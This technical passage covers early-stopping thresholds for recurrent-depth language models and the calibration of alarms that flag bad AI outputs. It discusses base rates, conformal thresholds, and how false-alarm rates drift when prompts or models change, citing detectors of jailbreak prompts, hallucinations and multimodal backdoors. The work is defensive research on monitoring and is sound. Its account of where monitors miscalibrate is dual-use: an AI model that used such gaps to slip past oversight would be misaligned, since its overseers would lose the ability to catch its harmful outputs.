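Some models apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so each pass produces a new intermediate prediction. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, stop such a model when the KL divergence between two successive passes falls below $5\times10^{-4}$. They did not calibrate this threshold, and it has no guarantee. The model needed on average 3.5 more passes for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. It scored 5.56 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with early stopping and 5.63 without. The fixed threshold therefore did little harm there, but an average score does not show how often stopping early changed an answer.

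Comparing successive passes has the same weakness as comparing adjacent layers, because many small steps can add up to a large change. If two tokens are tied and their log-odds move by 0.06 per pass, the divergence is about 0.00045 nats and the model stops. Thirty more passes at that rate would have raised one token's probability to 86%. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) proposes stopping when the update to the vector barely changes between passes twice in a row. This rule would also stop the model during a steady drift, when every update is the same.

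Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, compared two signals for stopping Ouro-1.4B early, the model's own trained stopping signal and a probe that Pagadala had trained. The model makes up to four passes. Pagadala used development questions to choose one threshold per benchmark, with a maximum accuracy loss of 1 percentage point, and then tested the stopping rules on 8,517 new questions. Which signal saved more computation depended on how the threshold was chosen. When only the measured loss had to meet the limit, Ouro's own signal saved more, by 2.2% of the four-pass total. When an upper estimate of the loss, obtained by resampling the questions, also had to meet it, the probe saved 5.3% more.

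With the looser rule's thresholds, accuracy fell by more than the 1-point limit on most of the test benchmarks. The stricter rule kept all nine measured losses within the limit, but when Pagadala tried the probe on Social IQa, a benchmark not used in development, accuracy fell by 3.26 points. Neither rule carries a formal guarantee, because each compares up to 204 candidate settings on the same questions without correcting for the number of settings tried. Under the stricter rule, the trained probe had no demonstrable advantage over the plain KL divergence between passes.

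### How many flags are correct

Even a well-calibrated alarm can be wrong most of the time if bad responses are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, and the alarm detects 80% of bad responses and flags 1% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are bad and the alarm catches 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, or about 7%, are correct. In general, the correct share is

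$$\frac{\pi\,t}{\pi\,t+(1-\pi)f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of bad responses, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. A conformal threshold at that rate needs at least 1,249 normal responses, and the higher threshold would probably also detect fewer bad ones. If one response in ten were bad, the original alarm would be right about 90% of the time.

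Test results can therefore look very different on datasets with different shares of bad cases. This alarm's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the detection rate, would be 0.14 when one response in 1,000 is bad and 0.88 when half are. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, covers domains in which the share of such statements differs by a factor of 37. In the domain where they were rarest, detection reached an F1 score of only 0.19, even with a threshold chosen for that domain. The same threshold scored 0.41 on open-domain questions, while one chosen for those questions scored 0.82. The gap between 0.41 and 0.82 is better evidence of poor transfer than the difference between domains, because both scores come from the same questions.

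A threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate without being able to detect bad responses. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, conformal methods remain valid even if the scores are random noise. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm based on random numbers would flag 1% of normal responses and only 1% of bad ones. Calibration also doesn't show that a flag indicates disagreement between layers. Control prompts and interventions are still needed to establish that.

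### When to recalibrate

The guarantee no longer holds when the kind of prompt changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to recognize jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. They set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's actual rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely push the rate above 8%, so most of the increase must come from the change in prompts. Calibrating on real users' prompts brought the rates closer to 5%.

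In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a detector based on text similarity flagged none of 192 calibration cases for either of two models. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. The same can happen with KL divergence between layers, because the conformal argument is the same for every score and fails when new examples differ from the calibration examples.

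Reweighting the calibration set can help if only the mix of prompts has changed. Suppose code made up 30% of the calibration prompts and now makes up 60% of the traffic. Each code example then gets a weight of 2 and every other example a weight of 0.57, and the threshold is the corresponding quantile of the weighted scores. This works only if the old examples of each kind still represent the new ones. For slow changes, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating on the most recent examples, although the threshold could then gradually adjust to a growing problem and fail to flag it.

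Reweighting cannot correct for fine-tuning or compressing the model, because the old scores came from a different version of it. The normal responses have to be run through the new version, and the standardization and threshold recomputed from the new scores. The same applies after training a new lens.

A threshold sometimes transfers between models. *HalluProbe* (2026) detects backdoors in models that process images and text, and its accuracy hardly changed when the threshold came from a different model. *HalluProbe* suggests that its method pushes the scores of clean and tampered models so far apart that the exact threshold matters little. But accuracy can stay the same while the false-alarm rate changes, and layer divergences usually overlap much more than these scores do.

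A quick way to check an old threshold after a system update is to run new normal responses through the system and count how many exceed it. If the threshold was set from 999 responses with a target of 1% and is still valid, about ten of 1,000 new responses should exceed it. Allowing for chance in both samples, 25 or more would exceed it in only about one in 200 such tests, so a count that high is a good reason to recalibrate.
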